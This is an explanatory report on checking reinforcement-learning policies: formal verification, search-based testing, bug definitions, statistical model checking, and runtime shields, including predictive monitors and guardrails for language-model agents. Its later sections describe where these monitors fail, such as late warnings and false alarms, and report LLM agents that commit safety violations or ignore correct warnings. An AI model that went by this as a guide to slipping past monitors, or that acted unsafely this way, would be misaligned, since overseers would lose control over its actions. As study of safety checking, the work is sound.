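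Eliyahu and colleagues also ran their checks while Aurora was still training. The properties that the finished network satisfied already held after the first of seven training episodes, and the others never held. The researchers suggest that the reward penalised some kinds of bad behaviour heavily and others too little.

A proof can also show that a policy does the right thing for a bad reason. DeepRM assigns processors and memory to jobs waiting in a queue, and an earlier check with whiRL had shown that DeepRM doesn't hold back small jobs when resources are free. Amir and colleagues proved in a few seconds the more general result that, when all the jobs in the queue are identical, DeepRM always prefers starting the second job to waiting, even when no resources are available. Its correct behaviour when resources are free came from a fixed preference for that job.

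### How large a policy can researchers verify?

Most of the 13 learned computer systems that Eliyahu and colleagues listed in 2021 had small networks of 20 to about 1,500 neurons. Verifiers have improved considerably since then. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a 2026 tutorial on one leading verifier, explains how graphics processors can calculate bounds for many pieces of the input range in parallel. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) reports that this approach works on much larger networks than exact solvers can handle.

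These advances mostly concern single decisions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise verification, which checks whether a policy can choose a forbidden action in a given set of states, from multi-step verification, which follows the policy and the environment over time. Step-wise tools are more mature. They don't need a model of the environment, but a tester has to know in advance which actions are unsafe in which states. Multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, so nobody can give a single figure for the largest policy it can handle.

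Even for single decisions, exact answers can take a long time to compute. In one comparison reported by Marzari and colleagues, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all the inputs for which an aircraft collision-avoidance network violates a property. A sampling method covered 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

For longer runs, engineers often look for a certificate, a function that proves something about every future step, as the stopping-distance invariant did for the cart. The time needed to check a certificate depends heavily on the system. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes certificates showing that a controller can steer a system to its target. Checking the main condition took under a second for a pendulum, but for a robot arm it took about 5 or 10 hours on a graphics processor, depending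 on the settings, and over 12 hours on an ordinary processor.

Using the structure of a problem can help more than using a faster solver. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) studies lines of vehicles that follow one another. Training and verifying a new controller for a whole line of 30 vehicles did not finish. Because the vehicles interact in the same way along the line, the researchers could instead verify a line of three and reuse the result, which takes the same amount of computation for a line of any length.

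A network's type affects how hard it is to verify as much as its size does. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that many verifiers accept only fairly shallow networks without memory, while the best robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models. Marzari and colleagues also list recurrent networks and transformers as open problems. With a recurrent network, the verifier must work out which memories the agent could have acquired, and a loose approximation will include impossible ones. Researchers best understand planning in the Sokoban DRC, which is recurrent, and Leela's T82, which is a transformer, and both types are especially hard to verify.

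Some methods check a policy without analysing its network. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes one that builds a model of how the policy behaves in its environment and checks that model. The number of layers and neurons therefore doesn't matter, but checking gets harder as the number of states grows.

### Searching for situations that are nearly hopeless

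Testing requires only a simulator, and it can find failures in policies that are too large to verify. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler and colleagues (2022) begin with a depth-first search that tries to complete the task without the agent. If the search backs up from danger to an earlier state and then finds a way out, that state is a boundary state, where one wrong action makes failure unavoidable.

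For the cart, a search that tries accelerating first passes through 9, 7 and 4 metres and reaches 1 metre at speed 3, where both actions lead to a crash. The search backtracks to 4 metres at speed 3 and finds that braking there avoids a crash. The tester then replays the actions that led to this boundary state and lets each policy take over. The 3-metre policy crashes, while the other two pass.

Tappler and colleagues also replay the actions only up to a few steps before a boundary state, then try every combination of actions for those steps. In the cart example, the cart is at 9 metres with speed 1 two steps before the boundary state. If the tester brakes once and accelerates once from there, the cart is at 8 metres with speed 1. The 5-metre policy then accelerates into the wall, a weakness that running it from the normal start does not reveal.

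Among agents trained to play *Super Mario Bros.*, the one with the most available actions failed about 38% of the simple boundary tests, while one that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10%. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training had taken several days on a computing cluster. Across agents and stages of training, higher reward went with fewer failures. The correlation was −0.7, about as strong as the link between reward and safety in the Atari audit.

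A failed test is a concrete example that anyone can replay, but a pass shows only that the agent succeeded in the situations tested. The search finds boundary states only along the route it took. Testers can also set the difficulty by choosing where to start the agent, so a 38% failure rate near the boundary doesn't mean the agent fails in 38% of ordinary games.

### Was the failure avoidable?

A tester who starts the cart in random positions will find that even the 6-metre policy sometimes crashes. For example, it crashes when it starts 3 metres from the wall at speed 3, but no policy could stop in time from there, so the crash doesn't reveal a fault. The 5-metre policy crashes from 6 metres at speed 3, which does reveal a fault, because braking immediately would have stopped the cart 3 metres from the wall.

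Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, build this distinction into their definition of a bug. V^π(s) is how well policy π does from state s, and V*(s) is how well the best possible policy does from there. A state is a bug if the two values differ. Suppose avoiding the wall counts as 1 and hitting it as 0. At 3 metres both values are 0, so the state is not a bug. At 6 metres V^π is 0 and V* is 1, so it is. The definition of a shallow property contains a similar condition.

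The definition doesn't identify which decision was wrong. A cart at 9 metres and speed 3 can safely keep going for one more step, but its state is still a bug state for the 5-metre policy, because the policy will fail to brake at 6 metres.

Confirming a bug can be as hard as solving the planning problem, because it requires showing that a better course of action exists. One method Steinmetz and colleagues tried is a short lookahead search, which tries every sequence of a few actions and lets the policy continue from the end of each. At 6 metres, one step is enough, because the 5-metre policy stops the cart after it has braked once. If the search finds nothing, there may be no solution from that position, or the solution may need more steps than the search tried.

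They tested neural policies on standard planning puzzles, using random walks to generate up to 200 test states for each puzzle. The table shows averages for six types of puzzle. For the first three, every action can be undone, so every state has a solution.

| Puzzle type | Failed states that had a solution | Failed states where two-step lookahead found one |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 100% | 97.8% |
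| Blocksworld | 100% | 65.3% |
| VisitAll | 100% | 19.8% |
| Floortile | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| MatchingBlocksworld | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Spanner | 0% | 0% |

In Spanner, the policy solved on average only 2.9 of about 143 test states, but the rest had no solution, so it made no avoidable mistakes. In Transport, all of the policy's failures were avoidable. Counting failures alone would not have shown this difference. The tests took hours rather than seconds, partly because these networks were slow to run.

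A tester can sometimes find a bug without any search. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) compares how a policy does from two states when one is known to be easier. At speed 3, the 5-metre policy stops from 5 metres but crashes from 6. More room cannot make stopping harder, so the crash from 6 metres must be a bug.

### Estimating how often a policy fails

Real brakes can fail. Suppose that each time the cart brakes, there is a 1% chance that its speed doesn't change. From the normal start, the 6-metre policy has to brake successfully three times in a row, so it crashes with probability 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Bounded model checking would show that a crash is possible, but that is true of almost any machine that can break down, so it is more useful to know how likely a crash is.

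Statistical model checking estimates the crash rate by simulating many runs. In 1,000 runs, the cart would crash about 30 times, and the 95% margin of error would put the crash rate between roughly 2% and 4%. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a version for neural policies that uses the network only to choose actions, so it works for any size or type of network, as long as there is an executable model of the environment.

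If no run crashes, the rate may still be above zero. To be confident to level c of seeing at least one crash when the true rate is p, a tester needs

N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

independent runs. Tappler and colleagues use the same formula to decide how often to repeat an action in a random environment. For c = 95%, it gives 299 runs for a crash rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and about 3 million for one in a million. Rare failures are therefore expensive to rule out.

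If a policy's true crash rate were 1% or more, it would complete 299 runs without a crash at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a policy with such a record has a 95% chance of being safe. In the *Super Mario* experiments, the researchers ran each test ten times. Ten passes in a row would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 26% at the tested state.

Simulation can still catch errors that other measures miss. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives an example from *Frozen Lake*, a game in which the player must cross ice without falling into holes. A network might copy an expert's action in every state except one, where it steps into a hole. Its accuracy would be almost perfect, but it could lose many games if it often reached that state. The researchers therefore recommend comparing the rewards of the network and the expert over simulated games. They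 show how the estimate for the best policy changes over 1 to 100 games. A hundred games are enough for a rough average, but even if the player never fell, they would rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

These bounds apply only to the conditions in the simulation. As *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) points out, the conclusions depend on how well the samples cover the conditions the policy will meet. With perfect brakes, the 5-metre policy would pass a million simulated runs from 10 metres but crash if the cart started a metre closer to the wall.

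## Can a runtime check with limited foresight keep an agent safe?

A shield is a program that checks each of an agent's actions before the agent carries it out. An engineer can use one instead of retraining a policy that sometimes crashes. Giacobbe and Kroening built a shield that simulates only a few moves ahead. With it, two Atari agents kept every shallow property, but it did not help with about half of the 43 properties. Later shields check further ahead, but each relies on knowledge that someone has to supply or the agent has to learn.

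### What a shield does

A shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from (a pre-shield) or let the agent choose freely and replace the action only if it is too dangerous (a post-shield). As Pranger and Könighofer explain, the replacement might be a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the safe action with the highest Q-value, which disturbs the agent's behaviour least.

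Either kind of shield requires a way to tell which actions are dangerous. Usually an engineer writes a model of the environment, and a program uses it to calculate the danger of every action in every state before the agent starts. To keep the calculation manageable, the engineer leaves out whatever doesn't affect safety. For example, the model for a robot crossing slippery tiles next to lava includes the robot's position but not the reward for reaching the goal.

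Nobody has such a model for most Atari games, because their rules are hard to extract from the original game code. Giacobbe and Kroening therefore use the console emulator as their model.

### The bounded-prescience shield

Before each move, the shield plays ahead for H steps in the emulator, where H is the prescience bound:

1. It takes the action the agent ranks highest and lets the agent's own policy play on from there. If no unsafe state appears within H steps, it permits the action.
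2. If an unsafe state does appear, the shield goes back and tries other continuations of the same action until it finds a safe one.
3. If the action has no safe continuation, the shield blocks it and moves on to the agent's next choice.
4. If it has to block every action, it gives up and lets the agent do what it would have done anyway.

Suppose the heat bar in *Assault* is almost full and the agent ranks firing first. The gun overheats in every simulated future that begins with a shot, so the shield blocks firing and permits the next action in the ranking, perhaps moving left. The shield doesn't change the agent's network, which still ranks firing first.

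A single safe continuation is enough because the shield checks again before the next move and can steer the agent towards that continuation. The paper's introduction describes a stricter rule that every continuation must be safe, but the formal definition requires only one. The stricter rule would block even moving left if a shot on the following move could overheat the gun.

With n actions, there are nᴴ sequences of H steps. Atari games have 18 possible actions, so in the worst case the shield must try 18³ = 5,832 sequences for H = 3 and 18⁵ = 1,889,568 for H = 5. It usually needs far fewer, because unsafe states are fairly rare and the actions the agent would take anyway are often safe. It also stores unsafe sequences from one move to the next. The search takes longest when the agent has no escape, because the shield must rule out every sequence.

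### What a few steps of foresight repaired

Giacobbe and Kroening added the shield to DQN and IQN with H = 5 and ran the 30 games for each property again. Without further training, both agents kept all the shallow properties in every game. A bound of 3 steps was also enough. If each step lasts about four frames, as is usual for Atari agents, 3 steps cover about 12 frames, slightly more than the 10 frames used to define a shallow property.

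The shield also prevented violations of some harder properties that the agents already kept in most games. It did not help where the danger had built up over a longer time. With or without the shield, DQN violated 26 of the 43 properties in all 30 games, and IQN violated 21 in all 30. To prevent a complete miss in *Bowling*, the shield would have to look hundreds of frames ahead. At four frames a step, 200 frames make 50 steps, and with 18 possible actions at each step, there are roughly 10⁶³ action sequences.

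The repaired properties show that the agents had not been taking escapes within three moves. Their average reward barely rose, so training had probably given them little reason to use those escapes. The result measures how much foresight the task requires, but it doesn't show whether the agents' networks could have looked that far ahead, because the emulator did all the predicting.

The emulator is also an unusually good model, because it predicts the game exactly and the shield can rewind it as often as needed. A robot can't predict its surroundings exactly or rewind them.

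### A crash beyond the bound

A cart is 8 squares from a wall and moving at speed 4. Before each move, the agent either brakes, which lowers the speed by 1, or coasts. The cart then travels as many squares as its speed, and it crashes if its distance to the wall falls to 0 or below. Without a runtime check, the agent coasts.

| Move | Coast once, then brake | Brake at once |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 squares, speed 4 | 8 squares, speed 4 |
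| 1 | 4 squares, speed 4 | 5 squares, speed 3 |
| 2 | 1 square, speed 3 | 3 squares, speed 2 |
| 3 | crashes at speed 2 | 2 squares, speed 1 |
| 4 | – | 2 squares, stopped |

A shield with H = 2 finds that coasting and then braking takes the cart 4 + 3 = 7 squares, which is short of the wall, so it permits coasting. The cart is then 4 squares from the wall at speed 4 and needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 squares to stop, so a crash is unavoidable. On its next check, the shield finds no safe sequence of two moves, so it falls back on the agent's original choice and the cart coasts into the wall at speed 4. If the fallback were braking, the cart would still crash, but at speed 2.

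With H = 3, the shield simulates one more move and calculates that the cart would travel 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 squares, which is too far, so it blocks coasting. Braking at once stops the cart after 6 squares.

Three steps are not always enough, though. If the cart starts 10 squares from the wall, the H = 3 shield permits coasting because the cart would travel only 9 squares in three steps. After coasting, the cart is 6 squares from the wall and needs 6 squares to stop, so it hits the wall. A shield with H = 4 would prevent this. To be reliable at every distance, the shield must look ahead v steps for a cart moving at speed v.

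Giacobbe and Kroening prove that their shielded policies are "bounded safe", meaning that the agent starts a safe sequence of H steps whenever one exists. The H = 2 cart meets this definition but still crashes, because no such sequence exists one move before the crash and the definition then allows any action.

### Backup controllers

The H = 2 shield accepts any final state that isn't itself a crash, including states from which a crash is certain. A model-predictive shield avoids this mistake by using a backup controller, a simple policy known to keep the agent safe when it starts from some states. The shield permits an action only if it can confirm that the backup could still keep the agent safe afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

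For the cart, the backup is to brake until it stops. This works whenever the distance to the wall is greater than v(v − 1)/2, which is 6 squares at speed 4. Coasting at speed 4 would leave the cart 4 squares away if it starts from 8, and 6 squares away if it starts from 10. Neither distance is greater than 6, so the shield blocks coasting in both cases after simulating one move. In this example, one step of foresight with a backup controller does better than three steps without one. The effective horizon result was similar for reward, in that how far a search must go depends on how well it can judge the states where it stops.

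Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent with this kind of protection never breaks its safety property if it starts in a state that the backup covers. The actions that the shield permits and those that the backup takes lead only to covered states, so the agent never leaves them. The proof assumes that a backup controller is available and that the model includes every transition that could really happen. Both are easy to provide for a cart that can stop, but no equally simple action makes an aircraft safe.

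A safe backup may also keep the agent from finishing its task. Jin and colleagues trained an agent to cross a small grid and then put obstacles on its route. The agent used Dyna-Q, a form of Q-learning that also learns a model of its environment and practises in it. Without a shield, the agent ran into an obstacle. With a shield that replaced every dangerous move with standing still, it stayed safe but never reached the goal.

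Their own shield uses the model to recalculate the Q-values of nearby states, assuming that the shield will keep correcting unsafe moves. With a prediction horizon of N = 0, the agent was still looping after 30 steps. With N = 1, it found a way past the obstacles. Over several starting positions, its routes were 6.2% longer than the best possible with N = 1 and 4.6% longer with N = 2, while the computing time per step rose from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds. The backup guaranteed safety at every horizon, so looking further ahead only made the agent better at reaching the goal.

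The obstacles in these experiments stayed in place, apart from a gate that opened in a second test. An obstacle that can move one square per step could be on any of 25 squares three steps later, and a cautious shield must allow for all of them. That is more than half of the squares in the grids Jin and colleagues used, which leaves the agent little room to move.

### Shields that permit some risk

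If brakes can fail, no action may be completely safe, and a strict shield will block everything. A probabilistic shield permits an action if its risk is low enough. The risk of action a in state s over the next h steps is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′, h − 1)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and m(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from there in the remaining steps. The calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after this one action.

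Suppose the cart's brakes again fail 1% of the time. From 8 squares at speed 4, coasting still makes a crash certain, while braking at once has a risk of about 3%. A shield with a 5% threshold permits braking, but with a 1% threshold it would permit nothing, so it needs a fallback rule. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then allows the least risky actions, which here means braking. For the cart, this is better than returning control to the original policy.

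A threshold for each decision doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. An agent that takes a 4% risk 20 times stays below a 5% threshold every time, but has a 56% chance of at least one accident. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving the shield a memory. The agent starts with a budget, such as a 5% chance of ever violating the property, and each risky action uses some of it. If the agent takes a 4% risk and survives, the remaining budget b must satisfy 0.04 + 0.96b ≤ 0.05, so it can be at most about 1%, which rules out a second 4% risk.

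In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) use a similar budget without a model of the environment. A learned function, called a critic, estimates the lowest future cost that can follow each action. When the agent's policy would exceed the budget, the shield mixes it with the action that has the lowest estimated cost, so the agent may still sometimes take a risky action. They prove a limit on the average cost that depends on the critic's accuracy, but they don't prove a limit on the worst case.

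### Shields that learn their model

The cart's shield needed the brakes' failure rate, which was 1%. In practice, someone would have to estimate this rate from data. If the brakes never failed in 100 trials, the simplest estimate would be 0, and a shield that used it would allow the cart to brake at the last moment. A 95% confidence interval from the same data runs from 0 to about 3.6%. A robust shield uses the worst value in the interval.

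Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues compared the two approaches on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and *Pacman*. The shields had between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. Shields built on simple estimates earned high rewards but often missed the required level of safety when they had small or moderate amounts of data. The robust shields met it throughout. This agrees with their proof, which guarantees the required safety with 95% confidence. However, the experiment measured safety on only 15 episodes for each of three training runs.

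The robust shields were more cautious than necessary until they had plenty of data. With very few samples, the intervals in one version of *Pacman* were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. For the guarantee to hold, the user must also know in advance which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability that any possible transition can have, because no number of trials can prove that an event never happens.

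Collecting the data is risky if the agent has to do it in the real world. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, update the shield while the agent trains. Their agent is given the possible transitions, but not their probabilities. Every 1,000 episodes, a program re-estimates the probabilities and builds a new shield.

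A cautious shield can be counterproductive, since it may keep the agent from visiting the states it needs to learn about. In a task where an aircraft avoids another plane, pessimistic estimates did not always produce safer policies. The agent found a fairly safe route early, and the shield then kept it on that route, although a safer one may have existed. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent's random exploratory moves, chosen 5% of the time, bypass the shield. This makes training somewhat less safe, but without it the agent missed more promising routes in two of the five environments.

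### A test of lookahead length

Brorholt and colleagues also varied how far ahead the shield calculates risk, from h = 6 to h = 200 steps. The shield permitted an action if, on pessimistic estimates, the agent could then stay safe for h steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualified, it permitted those within one percentage point of the safest.

The effect was strong in two environments. In *crossroads*, the agent chooses between two roads at the start and then follows its road for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but can lead to an unsafe state. In *gravity*, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints around a gravity well that may pull it in. The table shows the share of episodes in which the final policy was unsafe and the policy's average reward, over 100 training runs.

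| Lookahead h | *Crossroads*: unsafe | *Crossroads*: reward | *Gravity*: unsafe | *Gravity*: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 150 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 2.5% | 3.81 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In *crossroads*, looking 75 steps ahead was no better than looking 6 steps ahead. The final policy was as unsafe as that of an agent with no shield, with both scoring 9.57. The only decision that mattered was which road to take at the start, and by the time the danger was within the shield's range, the agent could no longer change roads. The cart had the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone who tested this shield at 6, 25 and 75 steps might conclude that looking further ahead was pointless.

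Results in *Gravity* changed gradually, and safety greatly reduced reward. Part of this loss came from not having the true probabilities. With a shield that used them, the agent was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes and earned a reward of 19.86. With the learned shield at h = 100, it was about as safe but earned only 8.27. Pessimistic estimates probably do more harm over longer horizons, because the pessimism at each step adds up.

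A longer lookahead showed no clear benefit in the other three environments. Episodes in the aircraft task end after 20 steps, so looking further ahead added nothing. In the other two, where the agent has to avoid a predator or holes in the ground, the unsafe share stayed between 3% and 5% at every setting. There is therefore no generally correct length, because it depends on how long before an accident the agent has its last chance to avoid it, which a designer may not know.

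### Learning the safety of a whole manoeuvre

A shield can account for distant dangers without simulating them if it has learned which manoeuvres tend to end badly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) start from a shield that checks one step at a time using hand-written rules, such as that a car must not enter a square where a pedestrian is standing. They let the agent choose between longer manoeuvres, called options, each of which takes the car to the next intersection in one direction. A critic learns the probability that the car will complete an option without breaking a rule.

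It learns this in much the same way that the Q-learner learned the value of the distant coin. If the last step of an option is 90% safe, the estimate for that step moves towards 0.9. If the step before is 80% safe, its estimate moves towards 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. When the agent reaches an intersection, the shield only has to look up a stored number for each option.

The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes dangerous options rarer but still possible. For example, if the agent is equally likely to choose two options with estimated safety of 90% and 10%, it will choose them 90% and 10% of the time under the shield.

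On one simulated city map, the car had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action, so braking right in front of a pedestrian could fail. The option-level shield led to 98% fewer violations during training than the one-step shield when the critic had learned beforehand, and 75% fewer when the critic learned along with the agent. The 75% figure is the fairer comparison because a critic that learns beforehand needs a separate phase of data collection. Both kinds of agent earned nearly optimal rewards by the end. Options alone don't explain the improvement, since agents with the shield that learned during training still committed 79% fewer violations than agents that used the same options and lost reward for violations.

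On a larger map, where the safe route is a long detour, agents with the one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. Ascari and colleagues wrote the four options by hand and assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors free of noise. They tested the method only on grids of up to 43 × 43 squares. Because the critic is an estimate, the shield cannot offer the guarantee that a verified backup controller provides.

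### Predicting violations by language-model agents

Agents built on language models send emails, edit files and operate equipment, and an action may look harmless until its consequences appear several steps later. Many runtime checks react only when a violation is imminent. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines a predictive monitor as one that estimates, from the history so far, how likely a given pattern of behaviour is within the next k steps.

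*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The paper's monitor reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often one combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. If the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 recorded steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, the estimated probability is about 17%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The monitor uses the chain to calculate the chance that the robot will remain safe, and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold.

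With a threshold of 90% and an estimate of 86%, for example, the check adds a warning to the agent's prompt that names the rule and the reason for concern. In tests with simulated household agents, these warnings cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents still completed 80% as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent instead cut unsafe behaviour by up to 94%, but the agents completed fewer tasks than with warnings.

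Wang and Wei also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. It gave a warning before every violation, but how early depended heavily on the threshold. In one collision scenario, the warning came 0.34 seconds ahead at a threshold of 30% and 23.87 seconds ahead at 70%. A third of a second leaves little time to react, but a stricter threshold makes false alarms more likely. The researchers had only 30 recorded runs for each driving scenario, which they acknowledge is far too few for the formal guarantee on their model's accuracy.

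*SafetyDrift* (2026) applies a similar method to the risk that grows as an agent gains access to data and tools. Its monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, with a false-positive rate of 11.8%. That rate would be a nuisance where violations are rare. If 10 of 1,000 tasks were heading for a violation, a monitor with these rates would catch about 9 of them and raise about 117 false alarms. The study also found that some types of task have points of no return and others do not. Where such points exist, as on the crossroads, a warning is useful only if it comes early enough.

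A guarantee for a language-model agent also depends on how the check recognises a violation. In a video game, the check can read the exact number of lives left from the emulator, but no program can decide with certainty whether an email reveals something confidential. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) therefore uses "certified" only for guarantees that take such judgements as fixed, or that limit risk under stated statistical assumptions.

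### Does more prediction make these agents safer?

Some newer guardrails use a language model as the world model to predict what a proposed action will lead to. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared agents that received no predictions, agents that could consult predictions as advice, and agents that had to revise any action the guardrail blocked because of its prediction. The table shows a safety score out of 100 for digital office work and the percentage of household tasks that agents completed with confirmed safety.

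| Agent | Office: none | Office: advice | Office: blocking | Household: none | Household: advice | Household: blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Blocking improved the safety score of all four agents in office work, but in the household tasks it helped only Gemini. It lowered task completion in office work for three of the four, by as much as 8.4 points for GLM. With blocking, the agents used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) in office work and three times as many in the household tasks.

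Advice had little consistent effect, even when the agents responded to it. In office work, they changed their action in 88% to 95% of the cases where they could have responded to a prediction. But of the changes that Zhao and colleagues assessed, at most 20% improved safety.

Part of the problem was that a model could be accurate overall but miss many dangerous actions, because most recorded actions were harmless. Predictions also became considerably less reliable further ahead. The bounded-prescience shield could extend its lookahead without losing accuracy, although it needed more computing to do this. A guardrail that relies on a language model's forecasts needs more computing and also loses accuracy as its lookahead grows.

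More accurate predictions might not be enough to keep an agent safe. Zhao and colleagues corrupted some predictions and found that the safety gains could persist, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent stop and reconsider, whatever the warning contains. They also gave agents predictions checked by running the proposed action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, but the agents still committed violations later in the task. A correct prediction about one action does not cover the actions that follow, and an agent can fail to act on a correct warning.
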